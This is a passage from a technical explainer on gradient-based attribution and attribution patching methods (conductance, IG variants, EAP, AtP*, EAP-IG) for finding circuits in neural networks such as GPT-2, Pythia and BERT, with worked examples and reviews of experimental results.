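This version treats the hidden layer as the input and moves all its activations together in a straight line from their baseline to their final values. At the point $(\alpha, \alpha)$ both slopes are $\alpha$, so each unit gets 1/2. Completeness holds for the same reason as for ordinary integrated gradients, and no activation can reverse direction along the path. Apollo Research uses this kind of straight-line path between adjacent layers.

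However, the line may pass through activations the network never produces. At its midpoint both units are 1/2, but in this network $z_2$ is always the square of $z_1$. Conductance uses only activations that some input produces, even if that input is an unnatural blend. Each layer also needs its own straight line and set of runs, and the attributions may not match from one layer to the next, whereas with conductance the attribution entering a unit always equals the attribution leaving it. In this network, the edge from $x$ to $z_1$ carries 1/3 of the change along the input path, but the straight line attributes 1/2 to $z_1$.

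#### An average gradient times a total change

The third version moves the input along its line, averages the gradient at each unit, and multiplies that average by the unit's total change. Arora and colleagues call this IG-inputs and trace it to Hanna and colleagues, who use it in EAP-IG, their method for scoring edges. Here $z_2$ changes by 1 in total and the average of $x$ is 1/2, so the attribution to $z_2$ is 1/2. Conductance gives more weight to the later part of the path, where $z_2$ changes fastest and the gradient is highest.

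The gap has a simple form. Write $g_j$ for the slope $\partial L/\partial z_j$ along the path. Conductance is the average of the product $g_j\, dz_j/d\alpha$, while IG-inputs is the product of the two averages. The difference between them is the covariance of slope and speed:

$$\mathrm{Cond}_j - \mathrm{IGinputs}_j = \mathrm{Cov}_\alpha\!\left(g_j,\, \frac{dz_j}{d\alpha}\right).$$

For $z_1$ the speed is constant, so the covariance is 0 and both methods give 1/3. For $z_2$ the covariance is $2\,\mathrm{Var}(x) = 1/6$, the amount missing from the sum. Arora and colleagues therefore consider IG-inputs a reasonable approximation to conductance when a unit changes at a roughly steady rate.

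Using more steps does not close the gap, because 5/6 is the exact value of the integral. Comparing the sum with the total change therefore cannot show whether IG-inputs has used enough steps, although this check works for ordinary integrated gradients. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a paper on a software toolkit for finding circuits, nevertheless states that EAP-IG satisfies completeness. That is true if the activations on a whole cut move together in a straight line, but not if the input moves and the gradients are averaged, as in the version by Hanna and colleagues.

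The error can occur even when the units do not interact. Suppose $L = 0.8 z_1 + z_2^2$, with $z_1 = x$ and $z_2 = x^2$ as before. Patching $z_1$ lowers the metric by 0.8, and patching $z_2$ lowers it by 1. Conductance and the other two versions give exactly these values. IG-inputs gives 0.8 to $z_1$ but only 2/3 to $z_2$, so it ranks the units in the wrong order. Wu and colleagues prove more generally that when the output is a sum of separate branches, conductance always ranks the branches by the size of their patch effects, while IG-inputs sometimes does not. They suggest that this case deserves attention because the residual stream is itself a sum, though later components usually combine its terms nonlinearly.

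#### One unit at a time

The last version leaves the network in its final state and moves a single unit from its baseline value to its actual value. With $z_2$ held at 1, the slope for $z_1$ is 1 throughout, so $z_1$ gets 1, and by the same reasoning so does $z_2$. These are the exact patch effects, because with only one unit moving, the fundamental theorem of calculus gives

$$\int_{z'_j}^{z_j} \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j}\, dz_j = L(\text{final state}) - L(\text{final state with } z_j \text{ set to } z'_j).$$

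The patch effects sum to 2 because the example is a product, like the earlier AND gate. This version has no practical use as an exact method, because it takes several forward and backward passes to compute what patching measures with one extra run.

Arora and colleagues call this calculation IG-activations in their main text, and in their appendix they write the same idea for a generic activation $y$. The result is the patch effect if $y is a single neuron, and the straight line in activation space if $y$ is a whole layer. IG-activations can therefore mean either a method that recovers patch effects or one that keeps completeness.

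In the appendix, one line in the derivation of conductance replaces the hidden curve with a straight line but leaves the gradients on the input path. Taken literally, that line gives IG-inputs, although the sum printed below it is correct. The appendix's sums for IG-inputs and IG-activations also omit the division by the number of steps. This doesn't change the ranking of units, but it makes every score grow with the number of steps.

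Conductance and the straight line in activation space both preserve completeness, and moving one unit alone recovers the patch effects. IG-inputs does neither in general, but it is popular because it is easy to compute and often close to conductance.

#### Edge weights built from node scores

Arora and colleagues also score the connection between two neurons by combining two node-level calculations. They compute how much of the receiver's activation comes from the sender, divide that amount by the receiver's activation, and multiply the result by the receiver's own attribution. This assumes that every part of the receiver's activation matters equally to the output.

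Suppose a receiver adds two senders, $A = x$ and $B = x^2$, and the metric is the square of their sum. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the metric goes from 0 to 4. Each sender supplies half of the receiver's final value, so the combined weight gives each edge 2. The edge integral gives 5/3 to $A$ and 7/3 to $B$, because more of $B$'s change comes late, when the metric's slope is steeper. Patching either edge alone lowers the metric by 3. The combined weights add up to the metric's total change in this case, but the method cannot distinguish senders that supply the same amount at different points on the path.

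### Tests against ablation

Removing units shows how much the choice of version matters in a trained network. Dhamdhere and colleagues took 100 photographs and found the ten filters with the highest conductance for each. (A filter is a group of neurons that look for the same pattern in different parts of an image.) They switched off these filters one at a time and measured the drop in the logit of the network's top label, then repeated the process with the three simpler scores. Each score's correlation with the drop was:

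| Score | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 |
| Conductance | 0.79 |
| Internal influence | 0.49 |
| Activation | 0.07 |

They regard the first result as an artefact, since removing one filter at a time is much like taking a gradient with a large step. But predicting a patch effect means predicting what happens when one part changes and the rest stays in place, and the simpler score did better at that.

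Conductance did well in tests of several filters together. Removing an average of 3.7 high-conductance filters, out of 5,484, changed the network's label. Removing the top ten by internal influence changed the label for only 5 of the 100 images. In another test, Dhamdhere and colleagues chose a few filters that scored highly across a class of images and trained new classifiers on them. Selecting five filters by conductance gave classifiers that averaged 69 per cent accuracy, against 57 per cent for gradient times activation. With 20 filters, the averages were 88 and 84 per cent.

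Shrikumar and colleagues tested groups of neurons more directly, in a network that recognises handwritten digits. They took the 10% of a layer's neurons whose activations differed most from baseline, reset them to their baseline activations, and compared the change in the output with the sum of those neurons' attributions. By completeness, the two must agree when the entire layer is reset, but they can differ when only part of it is, because the reset neurons may interact with the remaining ones.

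Integration brought no benefit in this test, since the average error of conductance in both layers was within 0.2 per cent of that of a single gradient multiplied by each neuron's difference from its baseline. DeepLIFT with its default settings had an error 8 per cent lower than conductance in the first layer and 43 per cent lower in the second. It took 15 seconds, while conductance with ten steps took 564. Shrikumar and colleagues had chosen an output before the softmax to avoid saturation, and they warn that a single gradient may do much worse where saturation occurs.

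### Baselines that disagree between layers

All of these methods need a baseline for the hidden units. Conductance runs the network on the baseline input and uses the resulting activations as the baseline at every layer. Methods that treat each layer separately can choose a separate baseline for each, and those baselines may be inconsistent with each other.

Mean activations, as noted earlier, have this problem. Suppose that in the worked example $x$ is 0 half of the time and 1 the other half. The mean of each quantity is then 1/2, but a network that receives $x = 1/2$ computes $z_2 = 1/4$, not 1/2. For the input $x = 1$, the attributions at each layer have to divide a different total:

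| Where the mean is used as the baseline | $L$ at the baseline | Change to divide |
|---|---|---|
| Input, $x = 1/2$ | 1/8 | 7/8 |
| Hidden layer, $z_1 = z_2 = 1/2$ | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Output, $L = 1/2$ | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The attributions within each row can be complete, but they cannot form a single account of how credit flows from the input to the output. A baseline of zero at every layer can also fail. Apollo Research points out that a sigmoid returns 1/2 when its input is zero, and that it is unclear whether the baseline should also set a layer's biases to zero.

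One way to avoid this problem is to use a real baseline input, such as the corrupted prompt in a matched pair, and take all hidden baselines from the same run. The other is to average the attributions over many baseline inputs, as expected gradients does, instead of averaging the activations. In the example, averaging the conductances from the baselines $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ gives 1/6 for $z_1$ and 1/3 for $z_2$. These sum to 1/2, which is the output minus its mean, and every other cut gives the same total.

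The baseline for attribution can also differ from the one used to test the circuit. When Arora and colleagues have no matched prompts, they compute attributions from a baseline of zero but mainly test the resulting circuits by setting the excluded neurons to their means. A neuron that always has the same large activation can then get a high attribution, even though setting it to its mean changes nothing.

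### Following whole paths

A unit's conductance combines everything that flows through it, and an edge's attribution combines all the paths that use the edge. Expanding the chain rule all the way from input to output separates the contributions of individual paths. Each path's contribution is the product of the local slopes along it, averaged over the points on the input line. The slopes have to be multiplied before they are averaged. For example, the local slopes on the path $x \to z_2 \to L$ are $2x$ and $x$. The average of their product is 2/3, which is the conductance of $z_2$, but the product of their averages is 1/2.

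The difficulty is the number of paths. In *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2021) dealt with this by searching for one strong path per input word. BERT is a transformer that predicts a masked word from the words on both sides. Even with only the embeddings at each layer as nodes, sentences of about ten words had at least a million paths, and including attention heads raised this to at least $10^{11}$.

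Lu and colleagues begin with a pattern that contains only an input word and the output, which covers every path between them. They then add the node in the next layer that preserves the most influence, and repeat this until the pattern has one node in every layer. In a second pass, they connect each pair of adjacent nodes through either an attention head or the skip connection that carries the embedding past the heads. For the baseline, they replace each word with the mask token.

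The routes found by the search used skip connections about three times as often as attention heads. For tasks such as subject-verb agreement, a single route through the embeddings carried roughly 30 per cent of all influence with the same sign, positive or negative. To test the routes, Lu and colleagues kept only the nodes on routes from words that favoured the right answer and set all other nodes to zero. On seven tasks the reduced model was 96 to 100 per cent accurate, compared with 71 to 95 per cent when they used conductance to choose the same number of nodes. When the routes also had to specify attention heads, accuracy fell to between 56 and 89 per cent.

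The reduced model can score well on this test without reproducing the original. On one task, matching a pronoun to the gender of its noun, BERT was right 73 per cent of the time and the reduced model 99 per cent. Keeping only the nodes that favour the right answer can remove the causes of BERT's mistakes. The search can also miss the strongest path, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. At each step it compares nodes by their net influence, so it may pass over a node with a strong positive path and a strong negative path that cancel.

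*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) addresses this cancellation. It multiplies each path's product of slopes by the change in the input before averaging, so the contributions of all paths add up to the change in the output. The contributions of the paths through a unit add up to the unit's conductance, and those of the paths through an edge add up to the edge's attribution.

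The paper's toy network computes $d = a + b - ab$. If a hidden unit $c$ computes the product $ab$, input $a$ reaches the output both directly and through $c$. With a zero baseline, $a = -1$ and $b = 2$, the direct path contributes −1 and the path through $c$ contributes +1. The attribution to $a$ is therefore 0, even though both paths contribute. At $a = b = 1$, the function is the OR gate from earlier. The two direct paths contribute 1 each and the two paths through $c$ contribute −1/2 each, for a total of 1. Patching one path at a time gives 1 for each direct path but −1 for each path through $c$, because removing either path through $c$ removes the whole product, so the four effects sum to 0.

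Similar cancellation occurred in a small network trained to recognise digits. One neuron in its first hidden layer was active on images of the digit 3 but had almost no net effect on the logit for 3. Among the 16,384 paths from this neuron to the logit, some made large positive contributions and others made large negative ones, and the total almost cancelled.

To find the strongest paths without listing them all, the method computes an upper limit on the contribution of any path that begins with a given sequence of units. It always extends the sequence with the highest limit and accepts a complete path once its contribution exceeds every remaining limit. Unlike the greedy search in BERT, this search guarantees that the paths it returns are the strongest. It handled a network with about $10^{28}$ paths on a laptop, but its running time is not guaranteed and could be impractical on other networks.

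## Attribution patching: scoring every edge with one gradient

The exact effect of patching one activation is the integral of the gradient as that activation moves from its clean value to its corrupted value. Attribution patching uses only the gradient on the clean run and multiplies it by the difference between the two values. This only estimates the effect, but one backward pass gives the gradient for every activation in the network.

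### The estimate

Let $L(z)$ be the metric when node $u$ outputs $z$ and the rest of the network computes as usual from the clean input. If $z_u$ is the node's clean output and $z'_u$ its corrupted one, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$L(z'_u) - L(z_u) \approx (z'_u - z_u) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_u}\bigg|_{\text{clean}}.$$

The left side is the patch effect, and the right side is "gradient times input" with the sign reversed and the corrupted activation as the baseline. Saturation is therefore likely to cause problems.

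In the 2023 post *Attribution Patching*, Nanda instead inserts clean values into the corrupted run, so he takes the gradient on the corrupted run and reverses the difference. Most later work on circuits uses the form above.

The AND gate shows what the estimate can do. The slope for $z_1$ is 1 when $z_2$ is clean and 0 when it is corrupted, which are exactly the loss and the gain that patching finds. With $z_2$ fixed, the output is a straight line in $z_1$, and a Taylor expansion of a straight line has no error. So interaction between two separate components does not make the estimate wrong. Errors come from curvature in the network's response to the patched activation itself. (Each activation is a vector, so interactions among its own coordinates count as curvature.)

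Nanda estimates that attribution patching takes roughly 30,000 times less compute than patching every attention head at every position in GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt. The model has 1,200 heads, so patching each one separately at each position takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass, and a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes.

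### Why edges are cheap

Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the estimate to connections. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, turned it into a way of finding circuits. The score for the edge from $u$ to $v$ is

$$(z'_u - z_u) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_v}\bigg|_{\text{clean}},$$

where $s_v$ is the sum that $v$ takes in. The algorithm is short:

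1. Run the model on the corrupted input and save every node's output.
2. Run it on the clean input and save the outputs again.
3. Run one backward pass from the metric and save the gradient at every node's input.
4. For each edge, take the dot product of the sender's change in output with the receiver's gradient.
5. Average the absolute values of these scores over all prompt pairs, and keep the $k$ edges with the highest averages.

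The absolute value in the last step stops positive and negative scores from cancelling across prompts.

Step 4 works because the residual stream is a sum of contributions. Changing any term in $s_v$ by $\delta$ changes $s_v$ by $\delta$, so all the edges into $v$ share the same gradient. GPT-2 small has 157 senders and 445 receiving inputs, so 602 vectors at each token position are enough to score its 32,491 edges. One matrix multiplication produces a 157 by 445 table of scores, and entries whose sender does not come before the receiver are discarded.

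The gradient at $s_v$ must include only the effects that pass through $v$. Nanda suggests picturing a separate copy of the residual stream that feeds only $v$, while all other nodes use the original.

For large graphs, the multiplication in step 4 takes more computation than any other step, because the number of dot products grows with the square of the number of nodes. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that for a 2.8-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open language models, the dot products take more computation than all the preceding steps, even with only one node per MLP. The usual description of EAP as "two forward passes and a backward pass" omits these dot products.

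### Large patches and rescaling

A linear estimate should work best for small changes. Nanda compared estimated and true patch effects in GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John prompts. The estimates were good for the heads' outputs, queries, keys and values, and for most whole layers, but poor for the first MLP and for the entire residual stream at a position.

For the stream, the main source of error is the rescaling step before each component, which earlier formulas left out. This step divides the stream by a measure of its length, so only its direction matters. For example, a stream with two coordinates might be $(1, 0)$ on the clean input and $(0, 1)$ on the corrupted one. Both have length 1, so the true change after rescaling is $(-1, 1)$. But at $(1, 0)$, a small change in the first coordinate changes only the vector's length, so the gradient with respect to that coordinate is zero. The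 linear estimate is therefore $(0, 1)$, which adds the new direction without removing the old one.

Nanda's fix treats the length as a constant during the backward pass, which gives the exact answer in this example. Kramár and colleagues analysed the same toy case and found that the fix generally helps when the two vectors are more than 60 degrees apart but often hurts when they are closer. An edge carries only one term of the stream, so patching it usually changes the direction of the total by a small angle.

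### A metric with no slope

ACDC, the search that tests edges one at a time, normally measures damage by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $p_k$ is the probability of token $k$ on the clean run and $q_k$ its probability after patching, the divergence is

$$D = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

It is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are the same and positive otherwise. A researcher who uses it does not have to decide which answers count as right or wrong, so it seems a natural choice for EAP as well.

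EAP gives every edge a score of 0 when the metric is $D$, because it takes its gradient on the clean run, where nothing has been patched and $q_k = p_k$. The slope of $D$ with respect to the logit of token $k$ is $q_k - p_k$, which is 0 for every token. The backward pass multiplies these zeros by other slopes, so the gradient at every edge is also 0.

Suppose two tokens have clean probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and a patch makes them equal. The divergence rises from 0 to 0.37, but its first-order estimate stays at 0. ACDC does not have this problem because it runs the patched network. Syed and colleagues avoid it by using the logit difference and similar task metrics for EAP. Taking the gradient on the corrupted run would also work, since the probabilities there differ from the clean ones.

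### The comparison with ACDC

Because ACDC's removals are permanent, each later test takes place in a partly corrupted network. EAP scores every edge in the intact one.

Syed and colleagues compared the two on three tasks for which earlier researchers had worked out a circuit by hand. Two tasks used GPT-2 small, one with the Mary-and-John prompts and the other with the war-date prompts. In the third, a four-layer transformer without MLPs completes the documentation of a Python function with the name of the next argument. They varied ACDC's threshold and EAP's $k$ to get circuits of many sizes, then counted the hand-found edges each circuit contained and the other edges it wrongly included. The area under the resulting curve (AUC) is 1 if every hand-found edge ranks above every other edge, and about 0.5 if the ranking is random.

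EAP had the highest AUC on two of the tasks, and ACDC with the KL divergence had the highest on the third. This was a striking result for a method that needs no search, but ACDC was not a strong baseline. Atkinson and Prakash (2024) report in their course notes, *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, that ACDC averaged an AUC of 0.596 across all the tasks in the original ACDC paper, compared with 0.692 for subnetwork probing, which learns which components to keep by gradient descent. Tiny transformers built to run a known program account for part of ACDC's low average. Conmy and colleagues recovered the circuit in one of these models perfectly, at any threshold, once they patched with zeros instead of corrupted activations.

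ACDC did better on another check, in which Conmy and colleagues ran the methods on networks with shuffled attention weights. These networks should no longer be able to do the task. According to Atkinson and Prakash, subnetwork probing and an older gradient score for whole heads still seemed to find circuits in them that performed well, while ACDC did not.

The hand-found circuits are also an imperfect standard. Syed and colleagues point out that people make mistakes when they map circuits, so a method's score drops when it finds an edge they missed.

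#### How accurate the scores were

EAP scores can agree with a hand-found circuit without matching true patch effects. Syed and colleagues compared the scores with the true effects on the Python task, where the model was small enough to patch every edge. The correlation was fairly weak ($R^2 = 0.27$), and the line of best fit had a slope of 0.531. They concluded that EAP makes effects look about twice as large as they are.

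The slope alone does not support that. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope equals the correlation times the ratio of the two standard deviations. The correlation here is $\sqrt{0.27} \approx 0.52$, so a slope of 0.531 means the estimates and the true effects have about the same spread. We would see this if the estimates were noisy, with some too large and others too small.

Attribution patching did overestimate the effect of a few edges. Syed and colleagues took the edge with the most extreme score and moved its value gradually from clean to corrupted. The logit difference followed a concave curve that rose most steeply at the start, so extrapolating from the initial slope predicted far too large an increase. The other outliers they examined behaved the same way, and all were edges from the embeddings. They suspect that a blend of two tokens' embeddings is an abnormal input for the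 model, which would also affect methods that average gradients over such blends.

EAP can still do well on the circuit comparison because that test uses only the ranking of edges. An edge that belongs in the circuit stays in it even if its score is twice as large as it should be. But an important edge drops out if its score is near 0. Kramár and colleagues looked for the causes of that error.

### Saturated attention

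An attention head compares the query at one position with the key at each position it can attend to. A softmax turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1. If a single key changes and everything else stays fixed, the weight on its position is

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a}},$$

where $a$ rises one for one with the key's score. Suppose that $a$ is 6 on the clean run, so that $w = 0.998$, and that the corrupted key lowers $a$ to −2, so that $w = 0.12$. The weight falls by 0.88. But the slope at $a = 6$ is only 0.0025, and a distance of −8 times that slope predicts a fall of 0.02. The estimate is about 45 times too small.

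Kramár and colleagues found many such misses in the largest Pythia model, which has 12 billion parameters. They ranked attention components by true effect and by estimated effect. Many of the components that the estimate ranked far too low were queries and keys, often where patching changed an attention weight substantially.

Their repair runs the softmax itself and uses the gradient only from there on:

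$$(w_{\text{patched}} - w_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\bigg|_{\text{clean}}.$$

In the example this uses the true change of −0.88.

For queries, the patched weights come from combining the corrupted queries with the clean keys, which takes about as much computation as running attention once. Keys are harder because each key affects the weights of every later query. Recomputing the weights separately for each of $T$ keys takes on the order of $T^3$ operations per head. When one score changes, the softmax keeps the other weights in the same proportions to one another, so the new weight on the changed key determines all the rest. Kramár and colleagues use this to reduce the operations to the order of $T^2$. Together, the corrections for queries and keys take less computation than two forward passes.

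An MLP's nonlinearity can also saturate. When the nodes are individual neurons, Kramár and colleagues reduce this problem by measuring each neuron after its nonlinearity. For edges that end at an MLP, they propose recomputing the nonlinearity, as they do for the softmax.

### Effects that cancel

A node affects the output directly, through its own term in the final sum, and indirectly, through later nodes that respond to it. If the two effects have opposite signs, a small error in estimating one can reduce the estimated total to zero. Suppose patching a node changes the metric by 1 directly and by −0.9 through a later layer, for a true effect of 0.1. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is −1, an error of 11 per cent, the estimated total is 0.

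GradDrop, the second repair, disrupts such cancellations by removing one layer at a time from the backward pass:

1. Choose a layer and set the gradient through its output to 0, so that no effect can pass through it.
2. Compute the attribution patching estimate for every node with this altered gradient.
3. Repeat for each of the $L$ layers.
4. For each node, add up the absolute values of the $L$ estimates and divide by $L - 1$.

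The divisor is $L - 1$ because removing the node's own layer always gives an estimate of 0.

Suppose the example node is in layer 3 of a 12-layer model and its indirect effect runs through layer 8. Removing layer 8 leaves the direct effect of 1. Removing any other layer still gives 0, so the final score is $1/11$, or 0.09. This happens to be close to the true effect, but the method doesn't guarantee that. With 36 layers the score would be 0.03. The exact score matters less than the fact that it is no longer 0, which lets the node rise in the ranking.

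GradDrop needs $L$ backward passes for each prompt pair, though reusing intermediate results cuts that work by about half. The forward passes stay the same.

### How much the repairs help

Kramár and colleagues call the method with both repairs AtP\*. They tested it on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, using separate nodes for each token position. They ranked the nodes by estimated effect, patched them in that order, and counted how many forward passes it took to find the $K$ nodes with the largest true effects, including the computation needed for the estimates.

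Plain attribution patching beat every alternative, including patching nodes in random order and patching them in groups to find the important groups first. On one pair of prompts, about the countries of Barcelona and Beijing, recomputing attention and using GradDrop both reduced the number of important attention nodes that ranked too low, and most of the gain came from recomputing attention. GradDrop mattered more for neurons. Two of the worst misses it corrected had direct effects about 5 and 12 times their total effects, a clear sign of cancellation. The median ratio was 0.77 among nodes with any direct effect.

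These misses were a small minority. Kramár and colleagues needed less compute when they aimed to find only 90 per cent of the most important nodes. The method was only somewhat less effective when the two passages of text were unrelated, so it does not seem to depend on a carefully matched pair.

Cancellation tends to depend on the exact prompt, so averaging over many prompts removes much of it. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend both repairs for a single prompt pair. For a set of prompts, they recommend only the attention repair for attention nodes, and plain attribution patching for neurons. They are less sure that a linear estimate is good enough for whole layers, where ordinary patching may be feasible.

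Their experiments tested the rankings of the estimates, not their sizes, so they do not contradict the weak correlation that Syed and colleagues found. They also covered only nodes. In an appendix on edges, Kramár and colleagues keep the attention repair but drop GradDrop, because scoring a node's outgoing edges separately already exposes effects that cancel. For edges into queries and keys in a short prompt of $T$ tokens, the repair multiplies the computation for the dot products by about $(T + 1)/2$, or 8 for 15 tokens.

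AtP\* did notably worse on the prompts about names when the true effects came from inserting clean values into the corrupted run, and this remains unexplained.

### Bounding what the ranking missed

Even with both repairs, an important node may still rank too low. Patching every remaining node would settle the matter, but at the price that the method was meant to avoid. Kramár and colleagues instead patch random groups:

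1. Form a random group by including each node with a small probability $p$, such as 1 per cent.
2. Patch the whole group at once and record the effect.
3. Repeat many times.
4. For each node, subtract the average effect of the groups without it from the average effect of the groups with it.

Each run provides evidence about every node. If nodes do not interact, the difference in step 4 equals, on average, the node's own patch effect. With simple pairwise interactions, the error is $p$ times the sum of the node's interactions with all the others, so $p$ has to be small.

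A statistical test then uses these differences to bound the effect of any node that the ranking missed, meaning any node outside the top 1,024, say. The bound is the smallest threshold $\theta$ for which the test can rule out, at a chosen confidence level such as 99 per cent, that any of these nodes has an effect of at least $\theta$. The test assumes that the effects of the groups are roughly normally distributed, which Kramár and colleagues found to be mostly true on inspection. Running the diagnostic on a set of prompts takes far less compute than patching the top 1,024 nodes on every pair.

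The bound applies to the effect of patching one node while the others stay clean. For a component of an OR gate, that effect is 0, and when $p$ is 1 per cent, the difference in step 4 is only about 1 per cent of the output. A low bound therefore does not rule out important components that have backups.

### Shortlists and evidence

Nanda presents attribution patching as a way to generate hypotheses, which more rigorous methods then have to confirm. For this purpose, underrating an important edge is much worse than overrating an unimportant one. An overrated edge wastes one run, because patching it shows that it has little effect, whereas an important edge with a low score never gets patched.

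Patching only the highest-scoring edges takes far fewer runs than patching every edge. In GPT-2 small, patching the top 500 takes 500 runs per prompt pair, compared with 32,491 for the full graph. Researchers can then report measured effects for those edges, even if the scores that selected them were inaccurate. If they instead take the top $k$ edges as the circuit without patching them, as EAP does by default, any errors in the ranking of those edges carry over to the circuit.

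Patching edges one at a time does not show that they work together as a circuit. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, which selects edges by optimisation, objects that EAP's scores ignore which other edges are present, and that the resulting circuits often lose faithfulness. Syed and colleagues found a partial remedy on the Python task: they used EAP to discard most edges, then ran ACDC on the rest. ACDC can detect when earlier removals have made an edge indispensable, and the combination recovered the hand-found circuit better than EAP alone.

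It cannot recover an edge that EAP has already discarded. Redundant edges are the most likely to be discarded, but adding the scores from the corrupted run, as Chen and colleagues do, can help them reach the shortlist.

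## Averaging gradients along a path to score edges

An important edge can have a gradient close to zero on the clean run because the network has saturated there. In 2024 Hanna and colleagues proposed averaging the gradient over several blends of the clean and corrupted inputs, much as integrated gradients do for a network's inputs. Their method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), found more faithful circuits than EAP on most of the tasks they tried, although its scores were hardly closer to the true effects of patching the edges.

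### The calculation

No sentence lies halfway between "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet". But the embeddings of the two sentences are lists of numbers, so one can mix them in any proportion, as long as the prompts have the same number of tokens. The method then works as follows:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and on the corrupted prompt, and save every node's output.
2. Choose a number of steps $m$, usually 5. For $k = 1, \ldots, m$, form the blend $e' + \frac{k}{m}(e - e')$, where $e$ contains the clean embeddings and $e'$ the corrupted ones.
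3. Run the model on each blend, run a backward pass from the metric, and save the gradient at every node's input.
4. Average the $m$ gradients at each input.
5. For each edge, take the dot product of the sender's total change in output with the receiver's average gradient.

As a formula, the score of the edge from $u$ to $v$ is

$$(z'_u - z_u) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_v}\bigg|_{e' + \frac{k}{m}(e - e')},$$

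with $L$ the metric and $s_v$ the sum that $v$ takes in, as before. If $m = 1$, the only "blend" is the clean prompt itself, and the method reduces to EAP. With five steps, the forward and backward passes take about five times as long. The large table of dot products takes no longer than before, because the sender's change is the same at every step and one can average the gradients first.

The saturated attention head from the previous section shows what the average adds. Its score $a$ fell from 6 on the clean run to −2 after patching, and its attention weight, $1/(1 + e^{-a})$, fell by 0.88. If $a$ moves in proportion to the blend, the estimates are:

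| Where the slope is taken | Estimated fall |
|---|---|
| Clean end only (EAP) | 0.02 |
| 2 steps | 0.43 |
| 3 steps | 0.69 |
| 5 steps | 0.78 |
| 5 steps, at the midpoints of the intervals | 0.89 |

Five steps still underestimate the fall, because the formula includes the clean end, where the curve is flat, and leaves out the corrupted end. Three steps already raise the edge's score far above the 0.02 that would have excluded it from the circuit. In a real model, the blend also changes everything else in the network, so the estimates will be messier.

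### What the score measures

Unlike conductance, EAP-IG does not account for when the sender changes along the path, so it is not a full path integral for an edge. Its scores across a cut therefore need not add up to the total change in the metric, however many steps one uses. The score is also not strictly an estimate of the patch effect, because a blended prompt moves the whole network towards its corrupted state, not just one edge.

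Later descriptions of EAP-IG often differ on where the path lies. *CircuitKIT* gives a formula in which the receiver's input moves in a straight line between its corrupted and clean values. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026), a study of why language models overstate their confidence, describes a path along each edge's own activation. *Beyond Patching* (2026) places the path in the space of input embeddings, as the original paper does. These are different methods with different guarantees. *CircuitKIT* also lists a separate algorithm that blends activations, so its formula for EAP-IG probably does not describe its own default.

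### Why KL divergence works again

EAP gives every edge a score of 0 when the metric is KL divergence, because the gradient of the divergence is zero at the clean run. On a blended prompt, the output probabilities differ from the clean ones, so the gradient is no longer zero.

In the earlier example, two tokens have clean probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and a patch makes them equal. The true divergence is 0.37. If the difference between their logits shrinks in proportion to the blend, the slopes at the five steps are −0.29, −0.19, −0.11, −0.05 and 0. Their average times the change in the logit difference (−2.2) gives an estimate of 0.28. The last step is the clean prompt, where the slope of this metric is zero, so only the other four gradients contribute to the estimate.

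EAP-IG can therefore use a metric that doesn't require a list of right and wrong answers. However, this metric counts any change from the clean output, even one unrelated to the behaviour under study.

### From scores to a connected circuit

Selecting the $n$ edges with the largest absolute scores, as Syed and colleagues did, can leave some nodes with no incoming edge or no outgoing edge in the circuit. In the faithfulness test, a node without incoming edges receives only corrupted values, so it produces the same corrupted output as if it were absent. A node without outgoing edges affects nothing. Hanna and colleagues remove both kinds of node and repeat this until no such nodes remain, since each removal can leave another node without incoming or outgoing edges.

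To lose fewer edges this way, they build the circuit backwards from the output:

1. Start with a circuit that contains only the logits.
2. List every edge outside the circuit whose receiver is already in it.
3. Add the edge on this list with the largest absolute score, along with its sender.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the circuit has $n$ edges, then prune.

Every node added this way has a route to the logits, but it may lack incoming edges because the search can run out of steps before it reaches them. If the search started at the embeddings instead, nodes might lack outgoing edges. Hanna and colleagues suspect that finding the best connected subgraph exactly is NP-hard, which would mean that no fast algorithm is likely to exist.

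For example, suppose a graph has four edges: embeddings to node A (score 5), A to node B (4), B to the logits (1), and embeddings directly to the logits (2). The two highest-scoring edges are the first two. Neither reaches the logits, so pruning leaves nothing. The greedy search picks the direct edge first and then the edge from B to the logits. Pruning removes B because it has no inputs yet, but the direct edge survives. With four steps, the search collects the entire graph. Its weakness is that it has to pick the weak edge from B before it can find the strong ones behind it.

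The search uses absolute scores so that the circuit keeps components that push against the right answer.

*MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) applies EAP-IG to graph neural networks, which compute on graphs such as road maps, and connects the edges differently. It takes the edges in order of score and, for each one not yet included, adds the highest-scoring complete path from input to output that passes through it, so the result never needs pruning. In a network with 18,240 connections that had learned to compute shortest paths, this method recovered the ten-parameter circuit that theory predicts. Plain EAP scores recovered it too, so the example is better evidence for this way of building the circuit than for averaging gradients.

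For language models, it may matter little whether the circuit is built from the highest-scoring edges or by the backward search. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) took the highest-scoring edges, pruned the stray ones and kept adding edges until they had a connected circuit of the size they wanted. The backward search gave them nearly the same circuits.

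### The 2024 experiment

Hanna and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small with six tasks:

| Task | What the model has to do | What changes in the corrupted prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | Complete the Mary-and-John sentence with "Mary" | The second "John" becomes a third name |
| Gender bias | Continue "The nurse said that" with "she" | "nurse" becomes "man" |
| Greater-Than | Give a later end year for a war that began in 1741 | The start year ends in 01 |
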